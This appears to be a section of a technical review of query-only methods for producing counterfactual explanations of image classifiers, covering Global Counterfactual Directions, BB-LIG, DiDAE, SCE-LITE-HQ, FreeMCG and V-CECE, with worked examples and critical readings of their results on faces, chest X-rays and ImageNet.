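If the classifier's score were a linear function of the code, w · z + b, its gradient would be w for every face. Faces would differ only in their distance from the class boundary, which the search in step 6 finds. The codes of diffusion autoencoders have such a shared direction for visible features like a moustache, and Sobieski and Biecek asked whether a classifier's decision has one too. On the CelebA-HQ faces, a single g-direction flipped 96.0% of the answers for age and 97.5% for smiling.

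The same shift in the code changes different pictures in different ways, because the decoder combines it with the rest of the code. In the paper's examples for age, the direction altered a woman's skin and mouth, but mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek found the change to the upper lip surprising, and suggest that the classifier may associate moustaches with older people.

Global Counterfactual Directions repeats the test on CheXpert, a collection of about 200,000 chest X-rays, using a new autoencoder trained on that collection. One g-direction per finding flipped 91.4% of the answers for lung opacity, 91.1% for fluid around the lungs, 89.4% for support devices, 78.3% for collapsed lung tissue and 74.7% for lung lesions. A single direction may work less well for lesions because they can be small and appear almost anywhere in the lung.

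### Comparison with DiME, ACE and TIME

The table shows results for age on CelebA-HQ. Sobieski and Biecek took the figures for the other three methods from earlier papers. A separate network counts the facial attributes that change, such as glasses or a beard. The version of ACE shown penalises the sum of absolute pixel changes (the l1 distance).

| Method | Access | Flip rate | Attributes changed | Face similarity | FID |
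|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Gradient | 97.0% | 2.10 | 0.66 | 18.7 |
| ACE (l1) | Gradient | 95.0% | 1.53 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| TIME | Labels | 89.9% | 4.19 | 0.63 | 20.9 |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | Scores | 96.0% | 4.51 | 0.82 | 9.5 |

Global Counterfactual Directions flips the classifier's prediction as often as the two gradient methods do, without using the gradient, and it keeps the person as recognisable as ACE does. But it changes three times as many attributes as ACE. The gap is smaller for smiling, where it changes 2.84 attributes and ACE changes 1.56.

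Some of the extra changes may be ones that normally come with age. On a measure designed to allow for attributes that tend to occur together, the method does better than ACE for age (3.92 against 5.40, where lower is better), though worse for smiling (3.74 against 2.61). Such changes make the pictures more plausible as portraits of older people but don't make them better explanations, because, as with TIME, the user can't tell which of the combined changes the classifier responded to.

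### Other directions for the same classifier

A single g-direction gives one counterfactual per photograph. To get more, Sobieski and Biecek also compute the surrogate's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how its gradient changes from place to place. The h-directions are the Hessian's eigenvectors, the directions along which the predicted total curves most strongly. They are at right angles to one another, so they should affect different features. For smiling, the best three flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of the answers, and each changed the cheeks and mouth differently. For collapsed lung tissue, one h-direction flipped 99.2%, far more than the g-direction.

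Computing the h-directions takes no further queries, but this also makes them less trustworthy. A function of 512 variables has 131,328 distinct second derivatives, and 8,192 scores can't determine them all, so the rest depend on the network's architecture and training. The most strongly curved directions may still be reliable, but nothing in the surrogate shows which ones are.

The g-direction also depends on choices unrelated to the classifier. Sobieski and Biecek computed it for age from five different source photographs and tested each version on 128 faces. The choice of photograph had little effect on the flip rate, which averaged 96.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the resulting pictures differed considerably, especially around the eyes and chin. The choice of λ also matters. With λ at 2 or 4, the class didn't change at all, and the smaller values produced two visibly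 different kinds of edit.

Sobieski and Biecek welcome the differences between source photographs as a source of variety, but these differences also make it risky to compute only one direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations in general as surrogates fitted to finitely many queries, and points out that several incompatible ones can fit equally well. A classifier may respond to both the eyes and the chin, in which case all five directions are partly right. But a user who sees only one direction can't tell what the other four would have shown, and its 96% flip rate doesn't help because all five have the same rate.

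### Irrelevant changes and BB-LIG

Sobieski and Biecek expect irrelevant changes from any query-only method, because the classifier's answers are a much weaker signal than its gradient.

More queries wouldn't fix this, however, because the results had already stopped improving at 8,192. The surrogate's direction is probably about as good as the latent space allows. The problem is that a step in this space changes the whole face at once, even if it follows the exact gradient with respect to the code.

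They therefore add a heatmap that is meant to separate the changes that mattered from those that didn't. It builds on integrated gradients, a method that follows a path from one image to another and adds up how much each pixel contributes to the change in score along the way. The original method uses the classifier's gradient at every point on the path. Their version, BB-LIG (Black-Box Latent Integrated Gradients), estimates it from the scores of neighbouring images. It moves the code along the g-direction until the classifier's output is about 0, which gives m images from the original x to an endpoint x′. The value for pixel i is

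(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/(m − 1) · Σ [f(xᵏ⁺¹) − f(xᵏ)] / [xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ]

where the sum runs over the m − 1 steps. If a pixel doesn't change in a step, that step counts as zero. The images come from the search for the counterfactual anyway, so the heatmap costs few extra queries or none.

In one example, a counterfactual for smiling changed the mouth, eyes, nose and hair clip. BB-LIG highlighted the teeth and the tip of the nose, and gave almost no weight to the rest. Sobieski and Biecek applied the same formula to a path in pixel space, from the photograph to a black image, and got a meaningless heatmap.

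The pixel-space version failed because, on a straight path to black, the formula gives every pixel that isn't already black the same value, which is the total drop in the score. Each pixel changes by the same fraction of its total change in every step, so its own change cancels out of the formula.

BB-LIG avoids this only because pixels change unevenly when the path runs through the latent code, which is a weak basis for an explanation. Suppose the score drops by 1.5 in the first step and 0.5 in the second. A pixel that rises by 0.1 in each step gets a value of 2, as does one that rises by 0.3 in each. A pixel that rises by 0.05 and then 0.15 gets 3.3, although it changed less in the step where the score dropped more. If glasses and wrinkles appear at the same pace, BB-LIG gives them equal weight even if glasses don't affect the classifier's score.

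On 128 images for each dataset and class, BB-LIG's heatmaps were more concise than a plain map of the differences between the two pictures. A concise heatmap may still highlight pixels the classifier doesn't use. A more direct test would be to copy only the highlighted area from the counterfactual into the original photograph and query the classifier again.

### What the autoencoder can't express

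The user needs an autoencoder for the kind of picture the classifier takes, but doesn't need the classifier's training data. For CelebA-HQ, Sobieski and Biecek used one trained on a different collection of faces. For CelebA and the X-rays, they had to train their own.

Replacing the diffusion autoencoder with older types of generator lowered the flip rate for age to 76% for one and 71% for the other. It also made the pictures less realistic and less like the original person. Sobieski and Biecek attribute this mainly to weaker generation and reconstruction.

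Even with a good autoencoder, the method cannot change fine details such as earrings, because they are in the noise pattern, which it keeps fixed. If the classifier treated earrings as a sign of age, the method would have difficulty revealing this and would probably find some other change that also made the classifier predict "old".

Flip rates don't reveal this problem. Sobieski and Biecek used an autoencoder trained only on celebrity faces to explain an ImageNet classifier, for pairs such as banjo and acoustic guitar or cowboy hat and sombrero. A g-direction flipped between 88% and 91% of the classifier's answers, which they take as evidence that the method works even outside the autoencoder's domain. The result could equally be a reason to distrust the flip rate. An autoencoder trained only on faces probably can't generate a recognizable acoustic guitar, and many of the images may have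 fooled the classifier without showing the object it identified.

The method also needs numeric scores, because a classifier that returns only labels may label all 8,192 variants of a clearly young face "young". Almost any source photograph will do, so a user who gets only labels could start from a borderline face. The halving search described earlier would find a realistic one if the user blended the codes of a young and an old face instead of their pixels. Variants of that face would receive both labels, and a surrogate could learn from those. Sobieski and Biecek did not test this.

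### A formula instead of a search: disentangled diffusion autoencoders

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) addresses edits that change many features at once. Its method, DiDAE, takes an image's code from an existing model such as CLIP, changes one feature at a time by moving the code along a direction, and trains a diffusion model to turn codes back into pictures. The directions are listed in a dictionary, and each ideally stands for a single feature, such as hair colour.

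The surrogate here is as simple as possible. Bender and Morik collect the classifier's outputs for many images and fit a linear function w · z to them. To flip the answer by changing only the feature with direction v, they add

δ = −2 (w · z) / (w · v) · v

to the code, which exactly reverses the surrogate's score. Take a code of just two numbers, with w = (1, 2), z = (3, 1) and v = (0, 1):

- The current score is w · z = 3 + 2 = 5, and w · v = 2.
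- The step is δ = −10/2 · (0, 1) = (0, −5).
- The new code is z′ = (3, −4), with a score of 3 − 8 = −5.

The first number, which represents another feature, stays the same. Changing that feature instead, with v = (1, 0), would take a step of 10, because the surrogate gives it half as much weight. For a feature that hardly affects the score, w · v is close to zero and the step becomes very large. The decoder then gets a code unlike any it has learned to decode. Bender and Morik suspect that some of their edits went outside the range the decoder could handle.

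In October 2026, Bender, Kunz and colleagues dropped this step size in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They record each feature's lowest and highest values in a set of real images, then move the feature to whichever of the two brings the score closer to the other class. They use the formula only to test whether this moves the feature far enough. In the example, the second number has to fall by at least 2.5 to reach the boundary. If its lowest value in real images is −2, the code becomes (3, −2) and the surrogate's score is −1, so the edit should work. If its lowest value is −1, the score falls only to 1, and changing this feature alone can't flip the answer.

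None of this uses the classifier's gradient. A user with query-only access queries the classifier once for each image in a collection to get its score, then once for each finished picture. The user also needs a decoder and a dictionary, which Bender, Kunz and colleagues provide for everyday photographs. Their method makes about 14 counterfactuals a second for faces, compared with 0.02 for SCE, a gradient-based method.

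DiDAE flips fewer answers, though. In one test, the classifier had learned from photographs in which blond hair and gender almost always went together. The researchers counted a flip only if a separately trained copy of the classifier also changed its answer. By this measure, DiDAE succeeded on 58.9% of faces and SCE on 96.5%. The classifier relied on both hair colour and gender, so after an edit to only one, the other was still evidence for the original class. Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe the outcome in such cases as close to a coin toss. A direction that changes everything at once avoids this problem, which helps explain the high flip rates of Sobieski and Biecek.

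Bender, Kunz and colleagues criticise Global Counterfactual Directions, TIME and LeapFactual for producing only one, entangled direction per classifier. They tested none of the three, and used an ordinary diffusion autoencoder with a fixed step size as a stand-in. They also overlook the h-directions, which provide several edits. Their criticism is still partly fair, because the h-directions are at right angles in the latent space but needn't correspond to separate features that a person could name.

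### Smoothed surrogates: SCE and SCE-LITE-HQ

A surrogate's gradient can also work better than the classifier's own. Bender and colleagues developed SCE (Smooth Counterfactual Explorer), which follows a surrogate's gradient even though the real one is available. They train the surrogate to match the classifier while discouraging abrupt changes in its output, so that the search doesn't get stuck on local irregularities. On a synthetic set of grey squares, SCE flipped all of the classifier's answers, compared with 2% without the smoothing.

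Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, combine this idea with Stable Diffusion 3, so the user doesn't have to train a generator. Their surrogate has nearly the same architecture as the classifier, but with smoother activation functions. Its training objective rewards four things:

- matching the classifier's class probabilities;
- giving intermediate answers for blends of two images;
- avoiding extreme confidence;
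- keeping the same answer when someone perturbs the image to fool it.

At each denoising step, SCE-LITE-HQ estimates the clean image, computes the surrogate's gradient on it, and shifts the latent code towards the target class. A mask limits the edit to the areas that have changed most so far. Generating one explanation takes 0.66 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for ACE on the same hardware.

For hair colour on CelebA, Zeid and Bender compared the surrogate's gradient with the classifier's own. The share of successful flips that also changed the answer of a second, smoothed classifier rose from 44.4% with the real gradient to 86.7% with the surrogate's. This comparison favours the surrogate, because the second classifier was trained in a similar way. But their figures also imply that the flip rate on the real classifier, which doesn't depend on the second one, rose from 63% to 83%.

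Both methods could in principle work with query-only access, because they differentiate only the surrogate. The user would need suitable images and the classifier's probabilities for them, and would have to guess a suitable architecture for the surrogate, since they couldn't copy the classifier's. Neither paper tests how much this would reduce accuracy.

Like LDCE's filter, smoothing may also hide real quirks of the classifier that an auditor would want to see.

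### Checking the result on the real classifier

A surrogate can match the classifier's predictions on almost every ordinary photograph and still lead the search to the wrong images. The search looks for images that the surrogate assigns to the new class, including those that the classifier would assign to a different one. Such errors are more likely on edited images because they differ from the photographs used to train the surrogate.

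Bender, Kunz and colleagues measured how many predicted flips were confirmed when checked. They trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using photographs selected so that it would rely on water jets. They then fitted a linear surrogate to the classifier's scores, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, and looked for the directions that mattered.

| Direction | Flips predicted by the surrogate | Verified flips |
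|---|---|---|
| Water jet | 444 | 92 |
| "hertfordshire" (automatic label) | 309 | 4 |

For the water jet, the real classifier changed its answer on only 109 of the 444 decoded images. In 92 of these, re-encoding the image confirmed that the intended feature had moved the right way. Ranked by the surrogate alone, "hertfordshire" would have been the second most important direction.

A predicted flip can fail because the surrogate is wrong about the classifier or because the decoder doesn't draw the intended change. Querying the classifier on the finished image detects either error but doesn't show which one occurred. Sobieski and Biecek's search makes this check on every candidate, and SCE stops only when the real classifier's answer has changed. SCE-LITE-HQ runs for a fixed number of steps, so a user would have to add a query at the end.

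Even a verified flip needs interpretation. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, Bender, Kunz and colleagues found a direction that was automatically labelled "tracks" and had 40 verified flips. The pictures showed that the direction stood for a view straight down a railway line, often with no car in it, and that the classifier labelled the empty line a freight car. This was a real fault, and they reduced it by retraining the classifier. But many of the edits had redrawn the entire scene, so the flips alone couldn't show which part of it had led to the freight car prediction.

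## Estimating a gradient from realistic variants of the image: FreeMCG

A surrogate only imitates the classifier, so it can mislead the search. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2024) introduces FreeMCG (Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradients), which doesn't need a surrogate. The method makes about a hundred realistic variants of an image, queries the classifier on each, and uses the outputs to calculate a direction in which to change the image. It repeats this at every step, so the direction can change along with the image.

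With the random directions described earlier, almost all the queries test speckle that no photograph contains. FreeMCG's variants differ from one another roughly as real pictures do, so there are far fewer directions to test.

### From variants to a direction

To make a variant, FreeMCG adds random noise to the image and has a diffusion model estimate the clean version in a single pass. Different noise gives a slightly different image. One variant of the young face may have deeper lines around the mouth, and another may have lighter hair. Each variant approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it looks realistic at moderate noise levels and blurred at high ones.

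Call the variants x₁ to x_K and their average x̄. The classifier returns a list of class scores f(xₖ) for each variant, and f̄ is the average of these lists. The estimated direction is

g = (1/K) · Σ wₖ (xₖ − x̄), with wₖ = (f(xₖ) − f̄) · (e − p)

Here e is a list with a 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class, and p contains the classifier's probabilities for the current image. The weight wₖ is a single number that is positive if variant k favours the target class more than the average variant does. The formula therefore adds whatever distinguishes the variants the classifier rates as older and subtracts whatever distinguishes the ones it rates as younger. Statisticians call this kind of average a covariance.

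The list e − p is the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to the class scores. For example, if four classes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and the second is the target, e − p is (−0.7, 0.9, −0.1, −0.1). A variant gets a high weight if it raises the target's score and lowers the current class's score.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens to adversarial directions. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x and y, and realistic images all have y = 0. The classifier has a single output, −x + 3y, which the user wants to raise. Suppose also that three variants lie on the line of realistic images and that both averages are zero, which keeps the calculation short.

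| Variant | Output | Variant multiplied by output |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) |

The estimate is the average of the last column, (−2/3, 0). The true gradient is (−1, 3), which points mostly off the line. A step along it would raise the output about three times as much as a step of the same length along the line, and an adversarial attack would take this direction. The estimate has no y component because y is the same in all three variants, so the queries contain no information about the effect of changing y.

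### The two theorems behind the estimate

Kim and colleagues justify the formula with two theorems. Both involve the covariance matrix C of the variants, a table of how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together.

The first theorem assumes that the image manifold is flat near the image and that every variant lies on it. Under these assumptions, multiplying the true gradient by C gives a direction along the manifold. Kim and colleagues prove this by writing the product as a weighted sum of the differences xₖ − x̄. Each difference runs along the flat manifold, so the sum does too.

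The second theorem relates this product to the covariance between variants and scores, which a user can measure. It assumes that the scores don't curve too sharply (their second derivatives are bounded) and that every variant lies within a distance δ of the average. The scores are then almost linear across the variants, and the covariance equals C times the gradient, with an error of order δ³. Since C times the gradient is of order δ², the relative error shrinks in proportion to δ. In the example, C has 2/3 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so C times (−1, 3) is (−2/3, 0). This matches the covariance exactly because the output is linear.

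The second result is older than FreeMCG. *The Ensemble Kalman Filter for Inverse Problems* (2012) uses the linear version to reconstruct unknown quantities from measurements without computing a derivative. *Ensemble Kalman Methods* (2022) calls the substitution "statistical linearization" and says it can replace the derivative in any standard optimisation algorithm. *Ensemble Kalman Diffusion Guidance* (Zheng, Chu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to diffusion models for tasks such as recovering an image from incomplete measurements. According to Kim and colleagues, that method uses at least 10,000 variants, compared with 100 in FreeMCG.

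The flat-manifold assumption also comes from earlier work. If the manifold is locally flat, one-step denoising projects onto it, so Kim and colleagues can treat their variants as realistic. *An Empirical Study of Sampling Hyperparameters in Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution* (2025) describes the gradient-based technique that gave FreeMCG part of its name. This technique differentiates through the denoised image so that each correction stays on the manifold.

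Both theorems work best when the variants are close together, but an explanation needs variants that differ visibly. If the variants differ only in faint shading, the estimate can't point towards grey hair. But if some have glasses and others don't, the manifold is unlikely to be flat between them, and averaging an image with glasses and one without produces something like a double exposure. The theorems therefore explain why the method should work for small changes, but experiments are needed to find out whether it works for large ones.

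### How many variants, and what they leave out

The estimate is a weighted sum of the differences between the variants and their average, so 100 variants give it at most 99 independent directions. If none of the variants has greyer hair than the original, no choice of weights will make the hair greyer at that step. Later steps use new variants, some of which may have greyer hair.

Whether 100 variants are enough depends on how many independent ways they vary. By the cosine formula for random directions, if they varied equally in 100 independent ways, the gradient estimated from 100 variants would have a cosine of about 0.7 with the true direction along the manifold. With 1,000 ways, the cosine would be 0.3. Nobody knows how many ways photographs vary, and the number surely differs between chest X-rays and ImageNet.

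Another problem is that C multiplies the gradient instead of just removing its off-manifold part. Classifier A from the section on TIME responds to wrinkles but not to glasses, and classifier B responds to both. Suppose their gradients with respect to these two features are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and that wrinkles and glasses vary equally across the variants, with a correlation of 0.8. The estimate for A is then (1, 0.8), so following it adds glasses nearly as strongly as wrinkles. The estimate for B is (1.8, 1.8).

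Unlike TIME, FreeMCG gives the two classifiers different directions, but its estimates are only about 6 degrees apart, while the true gradients are 45 degrees apart. Linear regression would undo this distortion by dividing by C, but the division is unreliable in directions where the variants hardly differ.

Kim and colleagues use a diffusion model that receives neither a class name nor a text prompt. They object that a prompt such as "a photo of a tiger", which LDCE uses, can bring what the generator has learned about tigers into the explanation. In FreeMCG, all the information about the target class comes from the classifier, but the generator still influences the result through the features it tends to vary together.

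### Which outputs the user needs

The scores in the formula are the raw numbers that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Commercial services rarely return these, but log-probabilities for all classes work equally well. For any one image, each class's log-probability is its raw score minus the same constant. This constant cancels because e and p each sum to 1, so the entries of e − p sum to zero.

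In the example with four classes, suppose a variant's scores differ from the average by (−1, 2, 0, 0). Its weight is 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5. Adding 5 to every entry gives (4, 7, 5, 5), and the weight is still −2.8 + 6.3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.5.

For a classifier that distinguishes only "young" from "old", one probability is enough, since the other follows from it. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, and a list of the top five isn't enough because the constant cancels only if every class is present. The classes on the list may also change from one variant to the next, and the target may not be among them. Rounding can cause a similar problem, because a target probability reported as 0.00 has no usable logarithm. If the service returns only a label, nearly all variants of a clearly young face get the same one, so the weights are at or near zero.

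### The full procedure and its query count

To produce a counterfactual, Kim and colleagues combine the estimate with a denoising process that starts from the user's photograph:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the photograph, at noise level 400 out of 1,000.
2. Estimate the clean version of each copy in one pass.
3. Query the classifier on all 100 clean versions.
4. Calculate the direction g from the answers. Each copy uses its own probabilities p, so the direction differs somewhat between copies.
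5. Take one denoising step with each copy, and shift it along g and slightly back towards the original photograph. A number β sets the strength of the pull towards the original.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the noise is gone, then average the 100 images.

The counterfactual is the average of the copies. It is sharp only if the copies have become nearly identical by the end, since averaging visibly different pictures would produce a blurred image. The procedure doesn't query the classifier on this average, so the user should add one query to check its class.

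The number of queries is the number of variants times the number of denoising steps. Kim and colleagues use 100 variants and a sampler with 100 steps, which gives at most 10,000 queries. If the 100 steps span all 1,000 noise levels, a run that starts at level 400 uses only 40 of them and needs 4,000 queries. At ten queries per second and $0.001 per query, one explanation takes 7 to 17 minutes and costs $4 to $10.

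FreeMCG needs a diffusion model for the right kind of picture, but no collection of photographs or surrogate. Its first explanation therefore takes about as many queries as the first from Global Counterfactual Directions, which needs roughly 8,300. A second explanation takes FreeMCG as many queries as the first, whereas Global Counterfactual Directions needs only 128 more and TIME at most five. For 1,000 photographs, FreeMCG would need between 4 and 10 million queries, or 5 to 12 days at ten a second.

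Users could probably manage with fewer variants. In a test on 100 images in the supplement to the 2025 conference version, FreeMCG flipped 42% of the classifier's answers with 10 variants, 45% with 50, and 46% with both 100 and 200. Using 10 variants instead of 100 would cut the number of queries to a tenth, but the images were less realistic (an FID of 160, against 133) and further from the originals.

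A simpler version omits the noisy copies. It estimates g at the current image, moves the image along g, pulls it slightly back towards the original, and repeats. On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that this version was sensitive to its settings and gave worse results. They used it for chest X-rays, with 18 steps of 100 variants each, or about 1,800 queries.

The same estimate can produce a heatmap. The user takes the current class as the target and averages the estimates over seven noise levels, which requires about 700 queries. The size of g at each pixel then shows how important that pixel is. On ImageNet, removing pixels in the order given by this map lowered the classifier's accuracy faster than using the orders given by three gradient-based maps. FreeMCG's map was also the least sensitive to slight changes in the image, with a sensitivity score of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for the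 next best method and 1.09 for the plain gradient. A query-only method could use such a map to decide where to edit, as MaskDiME does with the real gradient.

### The ImageNet test

Kim and colleagues compared FreeMCG with two gradient-based methods, DVCE and LDCE, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. The classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50. The target for each photograph was the class closest to its own in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. People rated the images for change towards the target, similarity to the original and realism. Higher scores are better in every column except FID.

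| Method | Access | Flip rate | Perceived change | Perceived similarity | Perceived realism | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE, without its robust classifier | Gradient | 85.8% | 2.38 | 3.26 | 2.77 | 71.4 |
| LDCE | Gradient | 61.7% | 2.59 | 2.87 | 2.59 | 63.0 |
| FreeMCG | Scores | 51.5% | 3.74 | 3.52 | 3.13 | 66.9 |

FreeMCG changed the classifier's answer least often, but people rated it highest on all three questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based methods often change the classifier's answer without changing anything meaningful in the picture, while FreeMCG's images often contain informative changes even when the answer stays the same.

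The pixel distances give this reading some support. DVCE's images were about as far from the originals as FreeMCG's (996 versus 1,001), but people saw much less of the target class in them, so the difference comes from the kind of change rather than its size.

Kim and colleagues collected the ratings from 158 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to the first version of the paper, participants scored each image on a five-point scale, but according to the conference supplement, they ranked the three methods' images against one another. The numbers in the table fit the first description, because an average rank among three methods can't be 3.74. They come without margins of error, so the smaller differences, such as 3.52 against 3.26 for similarity, are hard to judge. The gap in perceived change is more than one point, so it is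 less likely to be due to chance.

However, selection may have raised FreeMCG's ratings. Kim and colleagues generated its ImageNet counterfactuals with β at both 0.01 and 0.02 and chose the more informative result for each example.

### Whether an image that doesn't flip the answer is an explanation

A critic can object that an image which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged isn't a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues defined a counterfactual explanation as a statement of what would have led to a different output, and for 48.5% of the photographs, FreeMCG's image didn't change the output. A user who asks what would turn "cheetah" into "tiger" and receives a striped cat that the classifier still labels "cheetah" hasn't received an answer.

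Such a picture still suggests that stripes alone aren't enough for the classifier to predict a tiger, and the user can check whether the tiger's probability rose. But participants judged whether the picture looked more like a tiger, not whether the classifier responded to the change. The diffusion model may have drawn part of the change because that part often varies with something the classifier did respond to.

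Kim and colleagues list both flip rate and perceived change as measures of meaningful change. They suggest weighting similarity and realism by change, roughly as change × (similarity + realism). With perceived change, FreeMCG scores 24.9, DVCE 14.4 and LDCE 14.1. With flip rate, DVCE scores 5.2 and the other two each score 3.4. The formula is only a rule of thumb, but which method scores highest depends on whether the participants or the classifier decides that something has changed.

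Ratings for only the images that flipped the classifier's answer would help settle the dispute. Among those images, FreeMCG's may well be more useful explanations than DVCE's, even though FreeMCG produces fewer of them. The published averages combine images that flipped the answer with images that didn't. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers rarely validate the usual measures of counterfactual quality against human judgments, so this test is better than many others in that it asked people at all.

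The choice of baselines also favours FreeMCG. DVCE normally uses a second, robust classifier to correct the classifier's gradient. Kim and colleagues left this part out because they assumed that the user has neither the training data nor a robust model. Augustin and colleagues had added it because ordinary classifiers gave poor guidance, so DVCE's low score for perceived change was predictable and is little evidence of how well the full method works.

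LDCE also did worse here than in its own paper, where Farid and colleagues reported flip rates of 83.1% and 84.4% for its two versions on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Its flip rate in this test was 61.7%. Farid and colleagues drew each target at random from the four most closely related classes and tuned the settings on 10 to 20 examples, which may account for some of the difference. If LDCE can reach 83% with realistic images, FreeMCG trails it in flip rate by more than the table shows.

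*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer, stronger gradient-based method. It uses a heatmap to find the region to edit and prunes the adversarial part of the gradient, without a robust classifier. For someone who can only query the classifier, though, a comparison with TIME or Global Counterfactual Directions would be more useful, and FreeMCG's test includes neither.

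### Why half of the answers didn't flip

More accurate estimates probably wouldn't raise the flip rate much, since going from 100 to 200 variants had no effect. The pull towards the original matters far more. Kim and colleagues varied it on the same 100 images:

| β | Flip rate | Distance from the original | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 65% | 594 | 251 |
| 0.01 | 59% | 409 | 177 |
| 0.02 | 46% | 345 | 133 |
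| 0.03 | 28% | 300 | 101 |

Even with no pull, a third of the answers stayed the same, and the images were much less realistic. FID values run high with so few images, so they aren't comparable with those in the ImageNet test. The amount of initial noise had a smaller effect: 40% of answers flipped at level 300, 46% at level 400, and 36% at level 600.

A user could start with β at 0.03 and lower it only if the class doesn't change, much as TIME moves from weak to strong settings. Each retry would require another few thousand queries.

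The ablations don't include a run in which the classifier has no influence, which would be a useful control. Adding noise to an image and removing it can by itself change the image's class, as it did for 8.6% of faces in the tests of DiME. On ImageNet, the share of images that would land in the target class by chance is presumably small, since there are 1,000 classes, but it may not be zero, because the targets were closely related to the original class.

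### Chest X-rays

FreeMCG's flip rate was higher on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, where it changed 99.2% of the answers from a disease to "normal". DVCE, again without its robust classifier, changed 97.9%. The X-ray classifier has only six classes, and X-rays vary much less than ImageNet photographs, so 100 variants should more easily cover the relevant differences.

On the X-rays, FreeMCG's images were 2.6 times as far from the originals as DVCE's, and their FID was worse, at 42.5 against 23.6. Kim and colleagues again attribute DVCE's better scores to changes too slight to be meaningful. That is plausible, but they collected no human ratings for the X-rays, and such ratings were their main evidence on ImageNet.

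Some of the edits suggest faults in the classifier. When FreeMCG edited an image of an enlarged heart towards "normal", it made the heart smaller and the ribs more distinct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to associate visible ribs with healthy patients. In another case, the target was consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, but the edit looked more like fluid around the lung. They infer that the classifier links the two conditions.

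The images alone don't establish either inference, though either could be right. Kim and colleagues trained the diffusion model on X-rays from the same collection, so if small hearts and distinct ribs tend to occur together there, they may also occur together in the variants. The covariance would then include the ribs in the estimated gradient even if the classifier didn't use them, just as it included the glasses for classifier A. An auditor could test whether the classifier uses the ribs by making only the ribs more distinct and querying it again.

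### Later work

The 2025 conference version of FreeMCG makes a more modest claim than the first version. In the November 2024 abstract, Kim and colleagues wrote that explanations which leave the image manifold are "not actually faithful to the model". In the conference abstract, they object only that people can't readily make sense of them. The later claim is easier to defend, because if invisible speckle changes a classifier's answer, an explanation that shows the speckle does describe how the classifier behaves.

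Work on the covariance estimate has continued mainly outside the field of explanations. *Robust Ensemble Guidance for Scientific Inverse Problems* (2026) examines the errors caused by using a limited number of variants when scientists reconstruct an unknown state from measurements. Its results could help decide how many queries a step of FreeMCG needs, though a classifier's scores may behave differently from physical measurements.

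*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025), another query-only method for counterfactual images, edits the picture one step at a time instead of estimating a direction.

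## Choosing edits in words and testing them one by one: V-CECE

TIME, Global Counterfactual Directions and FreeMCG all change several features of a picture at once, so a user who gets back a face with new wrinkles and new glasses can't tell whether the wrinkles, the glasses or both changed the classifier's decision. V-CECE (Visual Counterfactual Explanations via Conceptual Edits) makes one named change at a time and queries the classifier after each. Classifiers A and B from the section on TIME differ only in whether glasses make a face "old", so the edit "add glasses" would tell them apart with one query.

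Spanos and colleagues built V-CECE to edit whole objects in images of streets and rooms. They argue that a diffusion model on its own may paint a blob that resembles a bus. The user then concludes that a bus changes the classifier's answer, although the classifier may have reacted only to the altered pixels.

### From a list of objects to a list of edits

The procedure has six steps:

1. List the objects in the photograph. Spanos and colleagues take the lists from the annotations that come with their datasets.
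2. Among the images that the classifier assigns to the target class, find the one whose objects are closest in meaning.
3. Compute the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the first list into the second.
4. Choose which edit to make next.
5. Paint it into the photograph with an inpainting model, a generator that redraws only a marked area.
6. Query the classifier. If the label hasn't changed, return to step 4, until no edits are left.

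The costs in step 3 come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The cost of substituting one object for another is the number of links on the shortest path between their words. The cost of inserting or deleting an object is the number of links from its word to the top of the hierarchy.

Suppose a classifier labels a street scene with a car, a person and a traffic light "stop", and the closest "move" image contains a van and a tree. In an invented hierarchy, the top splits into artefacts and living things. Cars and vans are vehicles, traffic lights are signals, and both groups are artefacts. Persons come directly under living things, and trees come under plants, which are also living things. The costs are then:

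| | Becomes van | Becomes tree | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Person | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Traffic light | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Newly inserted | 3 | 3 | – |

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing items at the lowest total cost, selects three edits: replacing the car with a van (2), replacing the person with a tree (3) and deleting the traffic light (3), for a total of 8. Deleting all three objects and inserting the two new ones would total 14.

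Turning a pedestrian into a tree has a low cost only because both are living things, which is irrelevant to driving. A user can rule out such an edit by giving it an infinite cost, which raises the lowest total cost here to 10. The lists also omit the objects' positions. The van in the "move" image may be parked at the kerb, while the substitution paints one in the lane where the car was.

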